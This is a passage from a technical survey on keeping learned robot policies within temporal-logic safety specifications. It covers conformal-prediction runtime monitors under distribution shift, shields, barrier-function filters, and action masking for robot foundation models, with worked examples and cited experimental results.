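The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful when violations are rare, because it limits missed violations to 10% of all runs. If the policy violates its formula in only 1% of runs, a monitor that never sounds an alarm meets that limit. To guarantee that the monitor catches at least half of these violations, the engineer must reduce δ to 0.5%, which takes at least 199 past runs. With exactly 199, the allowance is the largest error among them, and it may be so large that the monitor sounds an alarm on most safe runs.

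A monitor that makes a new prediction at every step has many chances to be wrong, so a 90% guarantee for each prediction does not hold for all of them together. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) addresses this problem for monitors that check a learned measure of safety instead of an STL formula. Its method keeps the chance of any false alarm during a run below a chosen limit, as long as the learned measure is valid.

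### Why a shift breaks the guarantee

The proof assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, point out that independent runs from the same distribution always meet this condition. It usually fails for runs from a different building. If people there change direction more often, the network's forecasts will be worse, and the new error is more likely than the old ones to be near the top of the list. An allowance of 0.25 m that covered the error in 90% of the old runs might cover it in only 60% of the new ones.

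The monitor, like the policy, therefore depends on familiar conditions. It may understate its uncertainty most where the policy is most likely to fail. Retraining the policy can also break the assumption, because the old errors came from the old policy's trajectories.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, restore the guarantee when the distribution of trajectories shifts by no more than an assumed limit ε. They increase the allowance until it is valid for every distribution within that limit. Their method measures the shift with f-divergences, a family that includes the total variation distance. Under total variation, the chance of any event can rise by at most ε, so if the error exceeds the allowance in at most 10% − ε of the old runs, it will exceed it in at most 10% of the new ones. The rule for p becomes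 (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up.

The table applies this to the docking robot's predicted margin of 0.4 m, with 99 past runs, 90% confidence and made-up errors.

| Limit on the shift (ε) | Error used as the allowance | Allowance (m) | What remains of 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90th smallest | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 95th smallest | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.09 | 99th smallest (the largest) | 0.80 | −0.40 |
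| 0.10 or more | None is large enough | Infinite | No useful limit |

When ε reaches δ, the shift alone could cause all the permitted failures, so no finite allowance is enough. This severely restricts guarantees about rare violations, because a guarantee that is useful only with δ below 1% can cover only shifts below 1%.

Only the change in the distribution of prediction errors matters, and it can be much smaller than the change in the distribution of trajectories. For example, on the floor that makes the robot roll 1 mm further at each step, every trajectory is different, but the forecasts may still be about as accurate as before. If they are, the old allowance is nearly right.

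### Tests of the larger allowance

Zhao and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay at least 60 feet above the ground. They created runs by adding random noise to one recorded flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for the past runs and 3.5 feet for the new ones. They estimated the shift at 0.142 and aimed for 80% confidence, so they set the allowance at roughly the 94th percentile of past errors instead of the 80th. When they applied conformal prediction directly to the margin, only the version with the larger allowance reached 80%. The indirect methods reached it without the larger allowance because they were more conservative.

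The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to show a box to a human inspector, move slowly near the inspector, and put the box down at a target. In the new runs, the box's range of starting positions moved by 1 cm along each of two axes. The estimated shift was 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the indirect ones, which again exceeded the 80% target. However, Zhao and colleagues left out runs in which the arm failed to place the box, so this test does not show whether the monitor would have predicted those failures.

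*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, extends the method to groups of drones and to formulas about which drones can communicate. Five simulated drones flew through obstacles at a reference speed of 6 in the past runs and 5.9 in the new ones. For an STL formula about one drone's safety and arrival, the direct method with the larger allowance generally exceeded its 80% target. But the estimated shift was 0.172, close to the limit of 0.2 where the allowance becomes infinite, even though the reference speed had changed by less than 2%.

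They also compared three forecasting networks on 100 new runs, with a target of 70%. The allowance was large enough in 78% of runs with the first network, 69% with the second and 87% with the third. The second network's shortfall from the target is well within chance variation. The third network did best on this measure although its forecasts were the least accurate, because its larger errors led to a larger allowance. A high success rate can therefore come from a monitor that is too cautious to be useful. The indirect methods were right in all of these runs, but their predicted margins were lower than necessary.

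Computing time can also matter. With ten drones, checking a run took 0.09 seconds with the direct method and 7.8 seconds with the indirect method, not counting the forecast. A 7.8-second delay would be too long for a collision warning.

These tests support the theorem for small, known shifts, but they do not cover a new building, a different kind of floor or unfamiliar human behaviour.

### Who supplies the limit on the shift

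In both studies, Zhao and colleagues estimated ε from runs in the new conditions, but only to check their theorem. They say that in practice ε is often unknown and acts as a tuning parameter. An engineer who already has enough runs from the new building can calculate a new allowance from them. The larger allowance is most useful when no such runs exist, but then nobody can measure the shift, so the guarantee depends on a value of ε that someone has chosen by judgement.

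A few new runs can help. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate how much more or less likely each past trajectory is in the new conditions and weight its error accordingly. If busy corridors are twice as common in the new building, past runs in busy corridors count for more. They use this weighting to learn STL formulas from data, but it could also apply to a monitor. The weighting cannot supply errors for situations that never occurred in the past runs.

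Another option is a measure of shift that counts small changes in the errors as small shifts. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes one that allows every error to grow slightly and a small share of runs to change completely. Suppose every error could grow by up to 0.05 m and another 3% of runs could change in any way. For 90% confidence with 99 past runs, the allowance would be the 93rd smallest error plus 0.05 m. An engineer may find these two limits easier to judge than a single ε, but still has to justify them. *When Environments Shift* (2026) derives a larger allowance from a limit on the error of a generative model, so the engineer has to judge how accurate that model is instead of how far conditions have shifted.

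### False alarms

Even a monitor with a valid guarantee may do more harm than good if people or other components respond to too many false alarms. Suppose a prevented violation is worth B unnecessary stops, the policy violates its formula in a fraction p of runs, and the monitor catches every violation in time. Stopping at every alarm is then worthwhile if the share of safe runs with a false alarm is below

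B × p/(1 − p).

If p is 0.1% and B is 100, the limit is about 10%. If B is 10, it is about 1%.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) made a more detailed calculation for two vision-language-action models controlling simulated robot arms. Its monitors did not use STL. It assumed that the robot resets and tries again after each alarm, and that a reset costs ten times as much as the running time of a typical successful attempt. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would save money only if it interrupted fewer than 2.0–3.3% of successful runs. On one of the models, a real monitor that checked whether the arm had stopped making progress interrupted 7.25% of successful runs, above its break-even rate of 1.0%.

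Safety monitors may be worth using even with more false alarms than this, because every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, which is much less serious than hitting a person. Monitors also become more valuable as failures become more common, which may happen after a shift in conditions. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues added noise to one model's actions so that it failed more often, one kind of monitor reduced costs in three of six tests.

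A false-alarm rate may not hold in new conditions either. The same kind of monitor, which used the model's internal representations, had a threshold chosen to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On held-out tasks, its false-alarm rate averaged 26.5%.

Training on margins could reduce false alarms. With an allowance of 0.25 m, a policy that usually keeps a 0.1 m margin would set off the monitor in most safe runs, while one that usually keeps 0.5 m would rarely do so. This benefit depends on the policy keeping its wide margins in the new conditions.

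### Whether a warning comes in time

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also measured whether a failing run could still be saved. They saved the state of the simulation at regular intervals and restarted it many times from each saved state. They either let the policy continue or ran a fixed recovery routine, in which the arm paused, put down anything it was holding and moved back before the policy resumed. They counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

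Of 66 failed runs by one model, only 14 had a state from which the policy could have recovered by continuing. When the policy could either continue or switch to a recovery routine, 34 had a recoverable state. In half of those 34, the last recoverable state came by step 64 of 220, but the progress monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average in the failures it detected. For the versions of the model with added noise, fewer failures were recoverable with the routine than by continuing. Whether a warning is early enough therefore depends on the available response as well as on the monitor.

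For the docking robot, the simplest response is to brake. At 1.5 m/s on a dry floor, where it can slow down at 2 m/s², it stops in 0.75 seconds and 0.56 m. On a wet floor, where it can slow down at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 3 seconds and 2.25 m. A warning one second ahead, when the robot is 1.5 m away, is therefore early enough on the dry floor but too late on the wet one. The engineer could make the monitor look further ahead, but longer forecasts usually have larger errors, so the monitor would need a larger allowance and raise more false alarms.

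## Shields and barrier-function filters that enforce a formula

Shields and barrier-function filters correct unsafe actions before the robot carries them out, whereas a monitor only warns. They work with any policy, including one that never trained on the formula. But they need a model of how the robot and its surroundings behave, and their guarantees hold only to the extent that the model is accurate.

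### Building a shield from a formula

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the construction with a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. A learning algorithm operates the valve and tries to save energy. The shield takes five steps to build and use:

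1. Turn the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the run violates the formula.
2. Describe the system with a second automaton, which lists the water levels that can follow each level and valve setting. It needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the real tank can do.
3. Combine the two into a game. At each turn the environment produces any observation that the model allows, and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the game reaches an error state. The tank's game has 602 states.
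4. Find the winning region, the states from which the controller can avoid losing for ever. Start with every state that is not an error, remove those in which every action could lead out of the set, and repeat until nothing changes.
5. During operation, block any action that could lead out of the winning region.

For the tank, states are removed by working backwards from an overflow. If the level is 98 litres and the valve must stay open for one more second, the tank could reach 100, so that state is removed. A level of 96 litres with two seconds left could lead to that state, so it is removed too. The shield therefore has to block opening the valve at 94 litres, three seconds before the tank could overflow.

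A shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the policy's choice when it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits both the model and the run so far. They keep the shield on after training because the policy may still choose unsafe actions.

The method needs formulas whose violations show up after finitely many steps. Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, point out that this excludes "eventually" and "until", since a robot that has not docked yet could still dock later. Adding a deadline solves this, because a robot that has not docked after 30 seconds has violated "dock within 30 seconds", but the automaton then has to count time steps. Alechina and Logan also note that the shield's size can grow doubly exponentially with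 the formula's length. The designer must also divide the robot's positions into a finite number of cells. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that real robots need requirements over continuous states and actions instead.

If conditions change, the shield may stop protecting the system altogether. Alshiekh and colleagues require it to work only in environments that fit the model, so they count any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the controller. If a new pump delivers 3 litres per second, the shield still permits opening the valve at 93 litres, and the tank can overflow in the third second. Once the observed levels contradict the model, the game counts as won, and the shield no longer has to block anything. Alechina and Logan call this choice debatable. A designer could make such an observation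 trigger an emergency stop instead.

### Allowing a small probability of violation

In a busy building, almost any movement carries some risk of touching someone, so a shield that forbids all risk might never let the robot leave its dock. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields for systems with uncertainty. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a version in which the risk of an action is the probability of a violation if the robot takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold. If every action is above it, the shield permits only the least risky ones.

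Allowing a little risk can help a policy learn. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone to deliver a package without hitting a building, with a 5% chance that the wind would push it off course. With the shield's risk threshold set to zero, the drone learned to fly all the way round the buildings. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, it learned a route between them, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with a zero threshold or no shield.

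However, the threshold limits the risk of each action, not of the whole run. If the threshold is 5% and the robot takes ten actions that each carry a 4% risk, the shield permits all ten, but the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports large failures of this kind. In one power-management task with a 1% limit, a threshold shield blocked nothing, and the agent reached a bad state with a probability of 47.9%.

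Heck and colleagues also prove that any shield that always keeps the probability of violation within a limit between 0 and 1 must sometimes interfere with a policy that already meets that limit. Suppose a lift takes the robot to floor A or floor B with equal probability. Each floor has a safe route and a shortcut that always ends in a violation, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one floor meets the limit, but a policy that takes it on both always violates the formula. When the policy selects the shortcut on floor A, the shield has no information about what it would have selected on floor B. The shield therefore has to block the shortcut on at least one floor, which interferes with the acceptable policy that takes the shortcut only on that floor.

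They solve this by deciding in advance which risks to permit. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add permissions one at a time from records of the agent's behaviour, as long as the worst policy the shield would allow stays within the limit. In the power-management task, this kept the probability of reaching a bad state at 1.0% while permitting 79% of the agent's choices. The guarantee assumes the model's probabilities are exactly right.

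### Limiting how fast safety can fall

Barrier functions suit robots that move continuously. A barrier function h gives each state a number that is zero or more if the state is safe. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. When h is large it may fall quickly, but near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary not at all. If h falls as fast as the rule permits, it shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt) and never reaches zero. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy requested.

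Suppose a robot is driving straight towards an obstacle and must stay at least 0.5 m away from it. Let h be the distance to the obstacle minus 0.5 m, which is also the robustness margin of the distance predicate, and let α be 1 per second. Because h falls at the robot's speed, the filter limits that speed to h per second. At 1.5 m from the obstacle, h is 1.0 m, so the filter reduces a requested 1.6 m/s to 1.0 m/s but leaves a requested 0.7 m/s unchanged. At 0.6 m, the limit is 0.1 m/s.

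Suppose the floor slopes slightly, so that the robot drifts towards the obstacle at 0.2 m/s on top of its commanded speed, and the filter's model omits this drift. If the policy keeps outputting full speed, the rate of change of h is −h − 0.2. Starting from 1.5 m, the robot crosses the 0.5 m line after about 1.8 seconds. Beyond the line h is negative, so the filter commands the robot to reverse. The robot settles at h = −0.2, or 0.3 m from the obstacle, where reversing at 0.2 m/s cancels the drift. It therefore violates the formula permanently even though the filter works as designed.

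Subtracting 0.2 from the speed limit fixes this, because the robot's commanded speed plus the drift then stays within the original limit. But the corrected filter must command reverse whenever the robot is less than 0.7 m from the obstacle. A robot that cannot reverse stops its wheels at 0.7 m but keeps drifting, crosses the line one second later, and hits the obstacle 2.5 seconds after that.

### Barriers for deadlines

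A fixed barrier can keep a robot out of a region but cannot make it arrive anywhere. Lindemann and Dimarogonas extended barrier functions to STL by letting the permitted region change with time, and Liu, Xiao and Belta (2023), in *Learning Robust and Correct Controllers from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using BarrierNet*, turn this idea into a general procedure. For a predicate h(x) ≥ 0 with a deadline, they use the barrier

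b(x, t) = h(x) + γ(t).

The function γ starts large enough to make b positive and falls to zero by the deadline. If b stays nonnegative, h must then be nonnegative by the deadline.

The docking robot must come within 1 m of its dock in 30 seconds, so h is 1 minus its distance from the dock. If it starts 6 m away, h is −5, and γ could fall steadily from 5.5 to 0. The filter then keeps the robot inside a circle around the dock that shrinks to a radius of 1 m. The earlier docking run stays inside this circle throughout.

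| Time (s) | 0 | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of the circle (m) | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Distance to dock in the docking run (m) | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Deadlines are harder to enforce than prohibitions because a robot can satisfy many prohibitions by standing still, but it has to move to meet a deadline it hasn't yet met. A robot at the edge of the circle has to approach the dock at 0.18 m/s or faster. If someone is standing 0.5 m ahead of it in a narrow corridor, the clearance barrier doesn't allow it to move forward. No action satisfies both barriers, so the designer has to decide which clause takes priority.

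Deadlines can also conflict. If a robot must reach one region within 2 seconds and another between 2 and 4 seconds, the two shrinking circles must overlap until it reaches the first region. Liu and colleagues add conditions that make each pair of circles overlap, and they drop each barrier once the robot completes the corresponding task. Pairs of avoidance clauses don't need this condition. Three circles can overlap in pairs without sharing a point, so a formula with several deadlines may need a further check. The procedure excludes "until" and nested time operators, and it requires circular regions for clauses that do not already hold at the start.

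*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) defines a deadline barrier, in seconds, as the time left minus the time the robot would need in the worst case. Suppose the robot is 5 m from its dock with 30 seconds left, its top speed is 1.5 m/s, and disturbances can slow it by up to 0.2 m/s. The trip takes at most 5/1.3 = 3.8 seconds, so the robot has about 26 seconds to spare. If the dock is on a vehicle that might drive away at 0.1 m/s for the full 30 seconds, the worst-case distance is 8 m and the spare time is about 24 seconds.

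The policy can do other things until the spare time runs out. This gives it more freedom than a steadily shrinking circle does, but a robot that has used up its spare time has none left to wait for a person in the corridor. The calculation also assumes that the robot can move in any direction without first turning or accelerating.

### Training through the filter

A designer can combine enforcement with margin training. Liu and colleagues do this with BarrierNet, a filter that forms the last layer of the policy's neural network. It selects the permitted action closest to the one the earlier layers output. Because the filter is differentiable, training can adjust both the policy and the shape of the barriers to increase the robustness margin.

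One test of BarrierNet used a simulated robot that had to reach one region within 2 seconds and another between 2 and 5 seconds, while avoiding two obstacles. With BarrierNet, the average margin by which the robot satisfied the formula was positive from the start of training. The same network without BarrierNet took about 150 iterations to reach a positive average margin, and its final margin was smaller. Barriers with randomly chosen settings and no training also satisfied the formula, but with a smaller margin than trained ones, because the robot reached only the edge of the second region. The simulation set no limit on the robot's acceleration and used the same dynamics in training and testing.

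### What the guarantees assume

Shields and barrier filters rest on similar assumptions, and a move to a new building can break any of them.

| Assumption | For a shield | For a barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | The model includes everything the system can do, with the right probabilities if it uses any | The equations of motion are right, or their error has a known limit |
| Correct state estimate | Each observation maps to the right state of the model | The filter computes h from accurate measurements |
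| Enough control authority | The robot can carry out the replacement action | Motors and brakes can change h as fast as the condition requires |
| A safe action at every step | The run starts in the winning region | Some action satisfies all the barriers at once |

According to the abstract of Könighofer's talk at ECOOP (2026), a programming-languages conference, the central assumption of shielding is that the world model is accurate. Könighofer and colleagues explain that if the model wrongly labels a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the system out of it. They add that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

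**State estimate.** If a sensor overestimates the distance to the obstacle by 20 cm, the filter in the one-dimensional example lets the robot settle 0.3 m from the obstacle, as it did with the drift. Requiring 0.7 m of clearance would compensate for this error, but not for an obstacle the sensor misses.

The one-dimensional example let the robot change speed instantly, but a real robot needs room to brake. If it is 1.5 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.6 m/s, it can stop in time on the dry floor of the earlier examples but not on the wet one, whatever the filter commands. A barrier based only on distance therefore works poorly for a robot with momentum. Liu and colleagues use high-order barriers, which apply the rate condition a second time so that it limits acceleration, but these still depend on knowing how hard the robot can brake.

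The filter also has to run often enough. If it updates only every 1.5 seconds, a robot moving at a permitted speed of 1.0 m/s would reach an obstacle 1.5 m away by the next check. Liu and colleagues leave the effect of such gaps to future work.

The filter's guarantee requires an action that satisfies every barrier at once, and sometimes none exists. For example, if two people walk towards the robot from opposite ends of a corridor, each at 1 m/s and each 1.2 m away, both clearances have h = 0.7. The robot must reverse at 0.3 m/s or faster to satisfy the barrier for the person in front, and drive forward at 0.3 m/s or faster to satisfy the one for the person behind. It can't do both, so the guarantee no longer holds.

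### A learned filter and its training data

Equations of motion are hardest to write for tasks such as handling soft objects using camera images. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) therefore learn their filter, LatentCBF, from data. In their main test, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Instead of equations, they used a world model, a network that predicts how its internal representation of the camera images will change after an action. They also trained a critic, another network that estimates how safe the arm can remain after each action. The filter samples thousands of possible actions and, from those the critic rates as safe enough, picks the one closest to the policy's choice.

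The critic has its own training distribution, which usually doesn't match the conditions in which the filter operates. The usual method collects data from a policy optimized only for safety, which may never grasp the bag, but in operation the filter must evaluate the actions of a policy meant to lift it. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the critic in the usual way, the filter made erratic corrections, and the arm spilled sweets in 20% of trials in which it attempted an unsafe lift. Drawing half of the data from a policy that performed the task reduced the violations.

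The labels caused another problem because people had marked each image only as a failure or not, so the critic's score could stay high until just before a spill and then drop sharply. The filter then had little basis for choosing between actions until it was nearly too late. Nakamura and colleagues added a penalty for steep changes, which produced a smoother score that behaves more like a robustness margin. The table gives results from 60 trials per method, spread over three starting positions.

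| Method | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to a safe policy when at risk | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smallest correction, without the penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

LatentCBF doubled the success rate by correcting unsafe lifts instead of stopping them. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that it has no formal guarantee, and 60 trials without a spill are compatible with a true spill rate of almost 5%. A filter can also cause a distribution shift for the policy it protects. They found that corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations unfamiliar to the policy, which then failed to finish the task.

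### Robust and adaptive filters

One way to address these problems is to build the filter for a range of conditions. Subtracting 0.2 from the speed limit is a simple example, and Yüksel and colleagues' allowance for disturbances is another. When the disturbance exceeds the allowance, the filter can fail gradually. If it allows for a drift of 0.2 m/s and the true drift is 0.3, a robot that can reverse settles 0.4 m from the obstacle, only 0.1 m too close. The allowance also makes the robot more cautious. On a level floor, the same robot will stop 0.7 m from every obstacle and may be unable to use a narrow corridor.

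Shields can also be made robust to the behaviour of other agents. Pranger and Könighofer's tool can replace the probabilities of another agent's actions with the worst choices that agent could make. Könighofer and colleagues modelled a second drone as trying to cause a collision, and the shielded drone never violated its safety requirement in training. The shield's guarantee holds for any behaviour of the second drone that the model allows, but not if that drone can fly faster than the model assumes.

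When the probabilities are unknown, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a range for each from sampled data and design the shield for the worst values in those ranges. The shield keeps a budget of permitted risk. Suppose the budget is 10% and an action causes a violation with a probability between 2% and 4%. At worst, the action uses 4 points of the budget. In the other 96% of cases the robot can continue with a new budget b, provided that

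0.04 + 0.96b ≤ 0.10,

so b can be at most 6.25%. A shield that relied on a single estimate of 3% would set b at 7.2%. If the true figure were 4%, the total risk could reach 10.9%, above the limit. In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that shields based on single estimates can indeed violate the safety requirement.

With enough data the ranges narrow, and the shield becomes less restrictive. However, confidence in them applies only to the environment that supplied the data. A thousand runs on dry floors can give a narrow range for the chance of skidding, but the chance on a wet floor may lie far outside it. The designer then has to widen the range by judgement, just as an engineer must choose how large a shift a monitor should allow for.

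An adaptive filter instead updates its model as it runs. If the robot commands 1.0 m/s and measures 1.2 m/s, the filter can infer a drift of 0.2 m/s and lower its limit. This works when the filter can detect the change early enough. The robot may not detect a wet patch just in front of an obstacle until it brakes. Heck and colleagues describe several shields that learn or revise their models from data, and say that these could provide guarantees if the learned model's accuracy were also guaranteed.

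Updating a shield during a run can break its guarantee even when the model is perfect. In the lift example, suppose a shield starts by blocking both shortcuts. When the robot reaches floor A and tries to take the shortcut, the shield calculates that permitting it there, with floor B still blocked, keeps the total risk at 50%, so it permits the shortcut immediately. In a run that goes to floor B, the same calculation permits the shortcut there. The policy then takes the shortcut on whichever floor it reaches and violates the formula every time, although each updated shield would have been safe if used unchanged from the start. Heck and colleagues avoid this by updating the shield only between runs.

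## Enforcing temporal formulas on large pretrained policies

A shield or barrier filter usually corrects an action that the policy has already chosen. Many large pretrained policies output a probability for every possible next action, so a program can also change those probabilities before picking an action. Such policies include robot foundation models, which learn from large collections of recorded runs and follow instructions like "find a mug", and language-model agents, which act by calling software tools.

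Retraining these models for each requirement is expensive, and the requirement may not exist until the model is in use. Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, give the example of a robot that is looking for a TV remote and must also reach a charger within 60 steps because its battery is low. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, train on temporal formulas by adding a loss term, and the drone policy that Wang and colleagues trained takes the formula as an input. But seven possible events give 7⁵, or 16,807, ordered instructions of five events each, so training can directly cover only a small share.

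### Masking actions that would violate the formula

Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDec*, apply STL formulas to robots that choose from a short list of movements. At each step:

1. The policy gives every movement a score, which normally determines its probability.
2. A simple model of the robot's motion predicts where each movement would take it.
3. A program adds the predicted position to the trajectory so far and evaluates the formula.
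4. The program removes every movement that would violate the formula and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

A softer version keeps every movement but adds β·e^(αr) to each one's score, where r is the predicted robustness margin and α and β are settings. Here is how both versions would treat the docking robot when someone is standing just ahead, with α = 1 and β = 5.

| Movement | Policy's probability | Predicted margin (m) | Hard masking | Soft reweighting |
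|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 70% | −0.1 | 0% | 23% |
| Sidestep left | 20% | 0.3 | 67% | 61% |
| Back | 10% | 0.2 | 33% | 16% |

The soft version still drives forward almost a quarter of the time. Kapoor and colleagues accept this because the motion model may be slightly wrong, and a movement that looks marginally unsafe may be harmless. Hard masking can also trap the robot in a forbidden region. If an error lets the robot enter, every continuation violates "always stay out", so the rule removes every movement, including the one that leads out.

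The experiments tested three navigation models, SPOC, Flare and PoliFormer, in simulated homes with randomly placed forbidden regions. For each set of 200 runs, the table shows the percentage that satisfied "always stay out", then the percentage that completed the task. The filter replaces an action that would violate this rule with a safe default, such as turning on the spot.

| Method | SPOC | Flare | PoliFormer |
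|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 72 / 82.5 | 75.5 / 82 | 77 / 82.5 |
| Filter | 100 / 72 | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 75.5 |
| Hard masking | 100 / 72.5 | 100 / 81 | 100 / 78.5 |
| Soft reweighting | 93 / 76 | 83 / 82.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |

The experiments also covered three other formulas: staying inside permitted regions, avoiding one region until the robot has visited another, and never returning to a region after leaving it. Hard masking always satisfied them and lowered task success by 4.5 to 13.5 percentage points. Across all four formulas, its task success was 0.5 to 5 points higher than the filter's. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but hard masking did better in all twelve comparisons.

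Checking one step at a time causes part of the loss in task performance. Suppose a policy is equally likely to take the left or the right corridor, and a forbidden region blocks 90% of the routes it would follow on the left and none on the right. If the program could sample whole routes from the policy and keep only the permitted ones, the robot would go left about 9% of the time. But neither turn at the fork breaks a rule, so masking leaves the choice at 50–50, and a robot that goes left is then forced onto routes the policy rarely takes. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses this by considering how likely the policy is to complete the task safely after each candidate action.

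Masking also helped a policy with prior safety training. On hazards involving fragile and dangerous objects, hard masking reduced the average safety cost of SafeVLA's policy from 0.205 to 0.015, while task success fell from 86.5% to 82%. For Flare, which did not have SafeVLA's training, masking reduced the average safety cost only from 0.192 to 0.115. The comparison used the benchmark's ordinary conditions, so it does not show how well safety training or masking works after conditions shift.

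Hard masking gives a strict guarantee as long as the assumptions behind shields and barrier filters hold. Soft reweighting gives no guarantee, only a higher measured satisfaction rate. In the motion model, the robot drives and turns exactly as commanded. When Kapoor and colleagues added random errors of about 5% to each forward step and 3% to each turn, satisfaction fell only slightly. But random errors partly cancel, while the errors from a wet floor that lengthens every step would add up. The forbidden regions also stayed still, so turning on the spot was always safe, but it would not protect a robot from someone walking into it.

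### Changing the policy's choices as little as possible

Checking only one step ahead cannot enforce a deadline, because a robot driving away from its charger violates nothing until the deadline passes. Yüksel and Aksaray therefore add a fallback policy designed only to satisfy the formula. A program simulates taking each action a and then following the fallback policy to the end. It sets J(a) to 1 if the whole trajectory satisfies the formula and to 0 otherwise.

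Suppose the dock is 2 m straight ahead and the robot covers 0.2 m per step, so the drive takes ten steps. With 12 steps left, the robot can still turn aside, because it needs one step to turn aside, one to turn back and ten to drive. With 11 steps left, only driving forward passes the test. The foundation model can therefore pursue its own task until the robot has to drive to the dock to meet the deadline.

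If p(a) is the foundation model's probability for action a, the new probabilities π(a) solve this problem:

minimise Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/p(a)), subject to Σ π(a)J(a) ≥ δ.

The quantity to minimise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The number δ is the required probability of choosing an action that passes. Let P be the total probability that the foundation model gives to passing actions. For δ = 1, the solution is

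π*(a) = p(a)/P if a passes, and 0 otherwise.

To see why, take any π that uses only passing actions. Since p(a) = P·π*(a) for those actions, the divergence equals

Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π*(a)) − ln P.

The sum is a divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when π = π*. The smallest change is therefore −ln P, which is large when the model gives failing actions very high probability. If δ is below 1 but above P, the passing actions have a total probability of δ and the others have 1 − δ, with the proportions within each group unchanged. Yüksel and Aksaray use δ = 1. A lower value would limit the risk at each step separately, so the risk could build up over a run, as it does with threshold shields.

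With δ = 1, the expression for π* is the same as in hard masking, and only the test for removing an action differs. Because this test looks ahead, one can prove that the robot will satisfy the temporal formula if the fallback policy succeeds from the start. In that case, at least one action passes at the first step. Whichever passing action the robot takes, the fallback policy can still succeed from the next state, so at least one action passes there too, and so on to the end.

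In one demonstration, Flare was told to "find an alarm clock" in a house with one clock in the bedroom and another in the bathroom. Without a formula, it went straight to the bedroom. A formula that banned the bedroom and required a stop at the charger made it dock first and then find the clock in the bathroom. In the main test, the robot had to find a laptop, visit three regions within 180 steps and avoid two others. Each table entry gives task success over 200 runs.

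| | SPOC | PoliFormer | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 81.5% | 100% | 100% |
| First fallback policy | 71.5% | 97.5% | 99% |
| Second fallback policy | 59% | 85% | 95.5% |

Every run with enforcement satisfied the formula, and no run without it did. The runs without enforcement are a weak baseline, however, because the models received no information about the regions. Task success fell most for SPOC, which learned only by imitation. Yüksel and Aksaray attribute this drop to the distribution shift that enforcement causes.

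Both fallback policies in this method were trained on STL formulas, the second with TGPO, which plans the timing of subgoals, and the first with another STL-based reward. A designer can therefore leave the foundation model unchanged but may still have to train a small policy for each new formula. The program checks the fallback policy in simulation, so a mediocre one restricts the robot's choices without causing violations, as long as it succeeds from the starting state.

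This is a hard guarantee, but it requires a deterministic robot whose motion matches the model exactly, in a building with a known layout and nothing else moving. If the robot drifts so far that no action passes the check, it follows the fallback policy, with no guarantee that it will recover. Yüksel and Aksaray did not test the method with dynamics that differed from the model.

### Choosing among sampled behaviours

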